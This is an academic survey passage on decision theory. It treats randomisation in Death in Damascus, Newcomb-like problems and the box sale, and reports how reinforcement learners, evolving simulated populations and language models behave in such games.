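An agent can work out the ex ante value of a policy without deciding whether she might be a simulation. She needs to know the payoffs, the dependence function F, and whether the dependant can still match her when she chooses at random, which F does not specify. Even if the payoffs stay the same, a change in the dependence between them can make paying for a coin to randomise with no longer worthwhile, or make cooperating for certain a mistake.

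### Death, a twin and a coin

Suppose the agent is in Damascus. Surviving is worth 1 to her, dying is worth 0, and travel is free. She can buy a fair coin for 0.2 and flip it to choose her city, and she has no other way to choose at random. Death always foresees a firm decision, so without the coin she is sure to die.

If Death also foresees how the coin will land, she dies under every policy, so she should not spend 0.2 on the coin.

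Now let a twin take Death's place, so that she dies if and only if the two of them end up in the same city. The twin has the same policy as she does, and if she buys a coin, it buys and tosses one of its own. If each stays in Damascus with probability p, the chance that they end up in different cities is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. With the coin, her expected value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so she should buy it.

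Death can take the twin's place. In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), Death cannot predict the agent's coin toss but may toss a coin of his own, and EDT recommends that the agent toss hers. In another version of the problem, Death could simulate the agent once, let the simulation toss its own coin, and go wherever the simulation goes. The agent's chance of surviving is again 2p(1 − p).

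A third kind of Death knows her probabilities and goes to the likelier city. She then survives with whichever probability is smaller, p or 1 − p. This is also 1/2 at best, so a fair coin is still worth 0.2. The difference between this Death and the twin appears if the only coin for sale is loaded. Suppose it lands heads 85% of the time and she may toss it only once:

| What the agent has to avoid | Survival with a fair coin | Survival with the loaded coin | Coins worth 0.2 |
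|---|---|---|---|
| Death who foresees the toss | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Twin, or Death who runs one simulation | 0.5 | 0.255 | Both |
| Death who runs three simulations and follows the majority | 0.5 | 0.193 | Fair coin only |
| Death who goes to the likelier city | 0.5 | 0.15 | Fair coin only |

The twin goes to the less likely city 15% of the time, just as she does, which gives her some extra chances to escape. A majority of three simulations chooses that city less often, because it gets heads 94% of the time. A Death who always goes to the likelier city gives her none of these extra chances.

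Errors in the forecast also affect what the coin is worth. Suppose two Deaths are each right 75% of the time about people who decide firmly. The first is equally accurate about coin tosses, so the agent survives a quarter of the time with or without the coin and should not buy it. The second cannot foresee a toss at all, so the coin raises her chance of surviving from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain that exceeds its price of 0.2. If the second Death were right only 65% of the time about firm decisions, his errors would already give her a 0.35 chance without the coin, and buying it would leave her with only 0.3 after subtracting the price.

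A twin can also match a toss if both base it on something they share. Neal imagines a person who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. Until she adds them up, the choice is as good as random from her point of view. But an exact copy remembers the same phone number. If both use it to choose a city, they meet every time, and the agent would do better to buy the coin.

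### Ahmed's "Dicing with Death"

Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) uses the offer of a coin as a counterexample to CDT. In his example, Death can predict whether the agent will buy the coin but not how it will land. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's proof that CDT never prefers buying the coin, whatever the agent believes.

With the values used here, let d be her probability that Death is in Damascus. The causal scores are

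U(go to Aleppo) = d

U(stay) = 1 − d

U(toss) = 0.5 × d + 0.5 × (1 − d) − 0.2 = 0.3

Since d and 1 − d add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more. So one of the two cities scores higher than the coin for every value of d, even if the coin cost a hundredth as much. Yet an agent who firmly chooses a city is sure to die, while one who tosses the coin survives half the time.

Lu replies that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee decisions so well yet be unable to predict a coin toss. Lu thinks the intuition in favour of the coin becomes much less clear once this is explained, and that a causalist may be entitled to reject it. The demand for an explanation is reasonable, but the twin seems to meet it without extraordinary powers. As an exact copy, the twin makes the same firm decisions as the agent, but it has its own coin and so can match her toss only by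 chance. Tossing the coin still raises her chance of surviving from zero to a half.

Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, makes a more detailed defence of CDT. A causalist who deliberates as Armendt describes ends up evenly torn, and something in her head then has to break the tie. To her, this works like a second coin, and a free one. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how the tie will break but not how the bought coin will land. Schwarz works through all four combinations, which give these average results with the values used here:

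| What Death can foresee | Agent who follows CDT | Agent who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The coin only | 0.5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only (Ahmed's case) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Schwarz counts the first two rows as counterexamples to EDT. But CDT does better there only because the agent who follows it gets a free random device that the follower of EDT has not listed among her options. An agent who compares whole policies would include staying torn among them and choose it in those two rows. In the third row she would buy the coin. Comparing policies therefore gives the best available result in every row, while CDT and EDT, applied to single acts, each sometimes do not.

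Schwarz also doubts that CDT recommends staying torn in Ahmed's case. If Death can foresee how the tie will break, an agent torn between the cities can be certain that she is about to die, so any definite choice looks better than staying torn. But once she expects to make a definite choice, another option looks better. If she expects to buy the coin, for example, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo would save the fee. No state of mind is then stable, and CDT may have nothing to recommend.

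Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the agent must give up her arms to use the coin. If she is confident that she will do so, she has good reason to think that she could go straight to Aleppo, have the same chance of surviving and keep her arms. But Death would foresee this change of mind, so a person disposed to reason this way never gets the benefit of the coin. Schwarz allows that deciding to toss the coin is still the best of the unstable states, which brings his view close to the ex ante verdict.

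### When Newcomb's predictor reads the odds

In Nozick's version of the problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random. Neal sees no good reason for this rule and suggests it is as odd as leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. Without the rule, the problem must specify how the predictor treats people who randomise, because that affects the best policy.

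Neal describes a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee any individual toss, predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. He is right about 80% of the people who one-box and 80% of those who two-box, so his record looks the same as if he foresaw individual acts with 80% accuracy.

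If the predictor foresees the agent's policy rather than her act, an agent who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 knows that he has filled the box. Given her policy, how her coin lands tells her nothing more about the million. If he treats even odds as one-boxing, her best policy is to toss a fair coin. She then gets the million for certain and the thousand half the time, for an average of $1,000,500. Against a predictor who foresees her act with 80% accuracy, she should one-box for certain, which is worth $800,000 on average, while one-boxing with probability 0.8 is worth only $680,200.

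Neal also mentions a proposal of Aaronson's, that the predictor should fill the box with probability p for someone who one-boxes with probability p. This is the dependence function of an exact copy. The predictor could simply run one simulation with its own coin. Here are the ex ante values for four predictors who are all perfect when the agent does not randomise:

| How the predictor treats a toss | One-box for certain | One-box 80% of the time | One-box 50% of the time |
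|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the result | $1,000,000 | $800,200 | $500,500 |
| Fills the box with probability p | $1,000,000 | $800,200 | $500,500 |
| Fills the box if p is at least 1/2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,200 | $1,000,500 |
| Leaves the box empty (Nozick) | $1,000,000 | $200 | $500 |

The first two rows are the same, although Aaronson's predictor is right only half the time about someone who tosses a fair coin. Whether the prediction matches the toss makes no difference here, because the million and the thousand add up separately. But in Damascus the agent survives only if the agent's act differs from Death's, so a Death who foresees the toss is much more dangerous than one who tosses his own coin. The third row differs from the second because F has a different shape.

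### A twin who wavers

When F is a straight line and the payoffs add up in this way, the ex ante value is also a straight line, so its highest point is at one end and no mixture can beat the better pure policy. This is why one-boxing with certainty was best against the 75% predictor, at $750,000 compared with $251,000 for two-boxing with certainty.

Cooper and colleagues have an example in which a mixture does win. The police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank, and each can cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and wakes twice to make the decision. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea cares only about her own results:

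| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting gains Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperating twice gains her 3. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p and Theodora cooperates with probability F(p) on each waking, the ex ante value is

2(1 − p) + 3 × F(p)²

Theodora is the indecisive twin mentioned earlier, who on each waking cooperates five times in six if Dorothea is certain to cooperate and one time in six if Dorothea is certain to defect. Her full dependence function is

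F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Certain defection is worth 2 + 3 × (1/6)² = 25/12, or about 2.08, and certain cooperation is worth the same, 3 × (5/6)² = 25/12. Dorothea does best by cooperating with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19.

The reason is easiest to see in a model that Cooper and colleagues build for this function. On each waking, Theodora behaves as if she ran three independent simulations of Dorothea and looked at what the majority did. She does the same with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. The chance that at least two of the three simulations cooperate is 3p² − 2p³, so

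F(p) = 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³)

which is the same function.

If Dorothea cooperates with probability 0.88, each simulation defects 12% of the time, but a majority of them defect only 4% of the time. Theodora therefore acts almost as she would if Dorothea always cooperated. Dorothea gains 0.24 from her own occasional defections and loses only 0.13 from Theodora's. The same effect made occasional two-boxing the best choice against Neal's predictor who runs three simulations.

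With one simulation instead of three, Theodora's function would be the straight line 1/6 + (2/3)p. She would behave exactly as before if Dorothea chose either action with certainty, but Dorothea would have no reason to mix, because each percentage point of defection would shift Theodora's probability by two-thirds of a point. The one-simulation column in the table below gives the values.

Cooper and colleagues also describe a second version with the same payoffs but a different link between Dorothea's and Theodora's choices. Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so if she means to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The probability that Theodora cooperates on both wakings is also 0.8p + 0.1, so her probability of cooperating on each waking is F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1). The square root cancels the square in the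 value, which becomes 2.1 + 0.8p.

| Dorothea's intended chance of cooperating | First version (three simulations) | One simulation instead | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | 1.78 | 2.39 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | 1.94 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.90 |

In the second version, Dorothea should cooperate for certain, even though there is plenty of noise on both sides and F is again a curve. So neither noise nor a curved F is enough to make mixing worthwhile. Mixing is better in the first version because Theodora's behaviour barely responds to small changes near certain cooperation, whereas in the second, a little more resolve from Dorothea always makes Theodora more likely to cooperate.

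The row for 0.36 shows that mixing is not worthwhile for its own sake. In the first version, cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst policy Dorothea could have, because she cooperates often enough to give up much of what she would gain by defecting, but too rarely for a majority of the simulations to cooperate very often.

### The box sale when the buyer can toss a coin

In the box sale, a buyer who follows CDT loses money if the seller can predict any randomness he uses. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who chooses between the boxes by tossing a fair coin that the seller can't predict. If the seller still predicts that he will take one box or the other, the box he takes contains the $3 half the time. He makes 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, and the policy is ratifiable.

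This does not help every causal decision theorist. Ordinary CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing the box that looks better. It is at most indifferent, and a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically remains just as predictable. The seller can also leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. Then no policy is ratifiable, because a buyer who expects to toss would rather keep his dollar, and choosing without the coin was already not ratifiable. The buyer may then suspect that the boxes are empty and avoid a loss by buying nothing.

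A more effective seller watches the buyer and empties the boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing the coin now causes him to lose the money, so CDT advises against it. He goes back to choosing a box without randomising and again loses 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who notices a coin toss no less realistic than one who predicts a choice.

To isolate the effect of the coin, Cooper and colleagues change the sale. The seller runs one simulation of the buyer. If the simulation takes a box, she puts $3 in the other one. If it takes neither, she puts $3 in one of the boxes at random. Exactly one box therefore always contains money. The buyer and his simulation have the same policy, and the only thing left unspecified is whether their coins are independent or always land the same way.

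| The buyer's policy | Independent coins | Locked coins |
|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Always buy the first box | −$1 | −$1 |
| Toss a fair coin between the boxes | +$0.50 | −$1 |

With independent coins, the simulation's toss is uncorrelated with his own, so the box he takes contains $3 half the time. Mixing evenly is the best policy, and the only one consistent with CDT once he allows that he may be the simulation. With locked coins, he always takes the box the simulation took, which is empty, so the best policy is to buy nothing.

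CDT rules out that policy for much the same reason as in the original sale. Exactly one box contains money, so whatever he believes about the simulation, he must think at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of containing $3. Buying that box therefore has a causal score of at least $0.50.

Suspecting that he is the simulation doesn't help. If he expects the real buyer to buy nothing, his choice as the simulation affects no one's money, so he is indifferent in that case. He still prefers to buy a box if he is real, so any credence in being real is enough to make him prefer buying overall. Cooper and colleagues show that dropping the ratifiability requirement doesn't help either. Even if the buyer can start with any beliefs about his own choice, and learns nothing about the simulation's choice from the fact that he exists, he ends up preferring to buy.

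Changing the number of simulations can reverse the advice even when the coins stay independent. In another variant, the seller runs four simulations. If all four do the same thing, she fills a box as before, and otherwise she leaves both boxes empty. An even toss, which earned $0.50 against one simulation, now loses $0.81 on average, because the four simulations rarely agree on a box. The buyer does best by buying only about 4.6% of the time and favouring one box by nearly four to one when he does, which earns him about a cent on average.

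### Ties to acts and ties to policies

In the sale with one simulation, a twin could replace the seller's computer. The twin would choose a box in another room, and the seller would fill the box it didn't choose. If the twin has the buyer's policy and its own coin, all the figures for independent coins stay the same. In general, a predictor who runs one simulation and copies its choice has the dependence function F(p) = p, and so does an exact copy. If the coins are independent in both cases, every policy has the same ex ante value against either, whatever the payoffs are.

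What separates the cases in this section is whether the dependant tracks the agent's act or only her policy. A tie tracks acts if the dependant's behaviour still varies with what she does after her policy is fixed. It tracks policies if, given her policy, the two acts are independent. Predictors and twins can each have either kind of tie:

| | Tracks her act | Tracks only her policy |
|---|---|---|
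| Predictor | Death who foresees how the coin will land | Death who runs one simulation with its own coin, or reads her probabilities |
| Twin | Copy that chooses by the phone number it shares with her | Copy that tosses its own coin |

In the left-hand column, randomising gives the agent no protection from a perfect match, but in the right-hand column it gives her an even chance of escaping it. If she flips a physical coin, the predictor might belong in either column. Neal points out that a predictor who simulates a person's thoughts in detail also has to simulate her surroundings, and he might simulate her coin accurately too.

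The distinction between knowing an agent's policy and knowing her act has no effect if she can't randomise, because she is then certain to do one thing. The distinction also has no effect on expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem or Lewis's version of the twin dilemma. It is decisive when the payoff depends on whether the two acts match, as in Damascus and the box sale.

Among ties that track policies, the best choice depends on the shape of F. A predictor who runs many simulations can estimate the agent's probabilities more accurately and respond to them however he likes. If three simulations out of four cooperate, for instance, he might treat her as cooperating with probability 0.75. Cooper and colleagues prove that with enough simulations, he can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as he likes. He cannot do the same for a rule with a jump, such as Nozick's, because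 no finite number of simulations can reliably distinguish someone who always one-boxes from someone who almost always does.

Many causal decision theorists will object that this leaves out what matters most. Two ties can have the same F and the same independence between tosses but have formed at different times, and that timing determined whether a causalist should pay for a pledge. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave the mechanism out of their model. They note that their ex ante value agrees with the causal one only from a standpoint early enough for the agent's policy to cause everything that depends on it.

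Supporters of FDT, such as Soares and Levinstein, need to know whether a dependant computes the agent's decision function, which F doesn't specify. A twin who computes it and a predictor who relies on a very good outward sign could have the same F, yet FDT might treat them differently.

The objection is right that F and the facts about randomisation give no one a reason to accept the evidential ex ante standard, though they are enough to rank policies for someone who already accepts it. But a causalist or a supporter of FDT still needs these facts. Even if she is convinced that her policy influences Death in the way her theory requires, she can't decide whether to pay 0.2 for a coin until she knows whether Death can foresee how it will land.

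## What learning programs and language models do

Computer scientists can build agents, put them into Newcomb-like problems and watch what they do. Such experiments show which theory's advice an agent comes to follow and how much it earns. They can't show which choice is rational, because causalists already accept that one-boxers end up richer and still hold that two-boxing is rational.

### Learning by trial and error

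In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to favour those that bring high rewards. The standard theory assumes that the program's surroundings respond only to what it does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) lets the reward also depend on the program's policy, which is its probability of choosing each action. One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving may earn the higher reward. But once drivers know that a whole fleet always drives carefully, they cut in front of its cars, and the fleet's journeys take much longer.

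The learners in the study estimate the average reward for each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In the study's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The average reward is therefore 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing. Averaged over both actions, the learner receives 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always one-box, which yields 10 a round.

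A learner that keeps trying both actions will not settle on that policy. If it one-boxes 90% of the time, it earns an average of 9 when it one-boxes and 14 when it two-boxes, so it starts two-boxing more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both averages fall, but two-boxing always earns 5 more. If the learner settles, it ends up two-boxing and earning 5 a round.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a learner keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and it increasingly takes whichever action looks best, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring can also settle on one-boxing, because it may never find out what two-boxing would pay.

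The two-boxing of these programs doesn't show that they are causalists, because it depends on the prediction tracking only their policy and not their individual acts. Suppose the predictor forecasts each act with 99% accuracy, even when the learner randomises. One-boxing then pays 9.9 on average and two-boxing 5.1, so the same program learns to one-box. Bell and colleagues consider predictions that track only policy more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's source code may know the probability of each act without knowing what the program will do on a given occasion.

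Their model treats a predictor and a twin the same way, because an opponent who draws its action from the learner's own policy has the same dependence function as the predictor above. Against such an opponent in a symmetrical game, a policy is ratifiable exactly when neither player could gain by abandoning it alone. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner that keeps exploring can therefore settle only on defecting. In another game, the players get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, so a learner could settle on it and earn 1 instead of 2.

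In Death in Damascus, an even mixture is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, but whether a learner reaches it depends on how it explores. Suppose the learner goes to the better-looking city 99% of the time and to the other 1% of the time. If Death draws his destination from the same policy, he finds the learner about 98% of the time. The learner's estimate for the better-looking city falls until the other looks better, and then the same thing happens there. Over a long period the learner might visit the two cities equally often, but it survives only about one time in fifty because Death responds to its current policy.

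A different kind of learner always chooses partly at random, giving a higher probability to actions it estimates to be better and becoming less random over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, which is again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In at least 20,000 simulated runs at each setting, the learner reliably reached this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

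The learner seems unable to settle on a policy in a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent has the learner's own policy. Always playing rock would work very well, since every round would be a draw. But once the learner plays mostly rock, paper looks better. In five simulated runs, the probability of playing rock kept rising and falling.

These difficulties arise because the learners assign values to single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies arrive at the one with the highest evidential expected value. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes another kind of learning agent, which generally chooses as EDT recommends when its environment predicts it.

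*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares whole policies by their worst-case expected value. With $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is also Lewis's threshold for these amounts. It also found the best policy in Death in Damascus. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn in these problems. The results show that a program can carry out the ex ante calculation, but not that one would discover the answer from experience.

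### Theories competing in a population

Topper assigned decision theories to simulated agents and let the successful agents multiply. In each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, and removed 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also gave 0.1% of the agents a new theory at random. Topper excluded EDT as too flawed and unpopular.

The first game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from Topper's earlier example: 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 1 when a defector meets a cooperator. The 10,000 agents began in three equal groups. Cooperators always cooperated, Defectors always defected and stood in for CDT, and the FDT agents calculated what to do. Before each game, every agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. In the first generation, FDT agents cooperated only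 when the signal said that the opponent was also an FDT agent. Topper's equations give these average payoffs:

| | Against Defectors | Against Cooperators | Against FDT agents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |

FDT agents did slightly worse than Defectors against the first two groups, but they gained much more from meeting one another. They came to dominate the population, even when Defectors started with a large majority. With that start, they needed the random changes of type to begin spreading. When the signal was right no more than 60% of the time, FDT agents always defected and had no advantage. They began to win when it was right about 65% of the time.

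This game tests similarity-based dependence, and the program guarantees the similarity because two FDT agents who receive the same signal always act alike. Any agents that cooperated with others carrying their own label would have earned the same, whatever their reasons. EDT agents given the same information would have made the same calculation.

The result also depends on there being no impostors. In a population of FDT agents, a defector who sent out the FDT signal would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 a game, compared with 6.7 for a real FDT agent. Topper acknowledges another oddity, which is that FDT agents still defect if the signal is wrong, even when everyone is an FDT agent and knows it.

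Topper's second game tests prediction-based dependence. Half of the 3,000 agents followed CDT and half followed FDT. Each faced the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with 1,000 in one box, up to 10,000 in the other and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 a round and CDT agents 1,100. FDT quickly took over, even when every agent began with CDT. When Topper chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, it did so in three of six runs.

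A causalist can accept these numbers. The predictor shows a full second box to 99% of FDT agents and 1% of CDT agents. Among agents who see a full second box, CDT agents earn 11,000 and FDT agents earn 10,000. Topper's program copies agents according to their total earnings, so it rewards the same disposition as the predictor. This is good evidence that FDT would spread wherever accurate predictors are common, but it doesn't answer the causalist's claim that someone looking at two full boxes should take both.

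In the third game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two-thirds of the average. Topper began with equal numbers of CDT agents, FDT agents and agents who guessed at random. The CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents 21.05, which was exactly right. We can learn little about CDT from this result, because Topper programmed the CDT agents to leave one another out of their estimates of the average, a treatment he calls "rather shallow". A CDT agent can predict what other CDT agents will guess, even though she can't influence it. If each CDT agent had expected the others to guess as she did, both groups would have guessed 20, which would have been right.

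Topper also mentions a human version of this game, which a Danish newspaper ran in 2005 with 19,196 entrants. The winning guess was 21.6. If all the players had followed the reasoning to its end, they would have guessed 0, so people resemble one another only loosely in this kind of reasoning.

### Language models told how similar their partner is

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine large language models, most of them fairly cheap to run, on similarity-based dependence. The main game was a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the other got 0. Each model was told to maximise its own points and that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. This first experiment assigned X rather than measuring it,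 using values from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten samples at each value.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Adding the percentage had very different effects:

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%, with a sharp switch to full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
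| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0%, with a more gradual rise to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none at 0% to full cooperation at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixes at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated did so for selfish reasons. As the percentage rose, they more often cited the likelihood that both players would make the same choice, and they rarely mentioned the players' combined welfare.

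The prompt doesn't specify what a partner who is 60% similar does the other 40% of the time. If it does the opposite of what the model does, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so EDT recommends defecting. If it defects the other 40% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting is worth 1, so EDT recommends cooperating. EDT recommends cooperating when similarity is above 75% on the first reading and above 50% on the second. Most of the models that made this calculation used the second reading, so some of the differences between models may come from the ambiguity in what 60% similarity means.

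There is good evidence that several models weigh the percentage against the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, without changing how much a player gives up by cooperating. On the second reading, this lowers the threshold to 20% and then 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma moved to nearly full cooperation at similarities between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which doesn't change the threshold, made no real difference.

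But other cues in the prompt also changed what the models did. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents were "different", Claude defected at every level and Gemma at almost every level. In a three-player game whose threshold is also 50%, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time.

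The most revealing test used meaningless scores. The models were told that an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and that the score measured how often the results matched. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare the models' behavior to a 2004 experiment by Burger and colleagues, in which people were more helpful to strangers who seemed to share their birthday. A shared birthday, like a random score, is poor evidence of how someone will decide, so neither result shows a response to the kind of similarity that matters under EDT.

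Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from how often pairs of models gave the same answers to test questions, and then had the models play each other. With scores from a test of moral choices, the average payoff was 1.73, where full cooperation gives 2. With scores from very hard academic questions, on which the models often disagreed, it was 1.02. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on those hard questions, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. A high score doesn't guarantee a matching choice, however, because GPT 5.4 mini defects whatever the score, and a partner that cooperates with it gets nothing.

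Shared identity seems to affect cooperation less than expected correlation does. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Such results can be fragile, though. *More at Stake* (2026) found that in repeated dilemmas, cooperation varied with the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. With no payoff above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

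Models that accept the same facts about similarity can still disagree about what to do. In one response at 100% similarity, Claude reasoned that both players think identically, that defecting is better for each whatever the other does, and that both will therefore defect. Other models reasoned from the same premise that if they cooperated, the other player would too. This is the disagreement between causalists and evidentialists, and Kundu and colleagues say their experiments are unlikely to settle it. They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably. This is weak support for EDT, because a model could have picked up the attitude from its training without having found a better argument for it.
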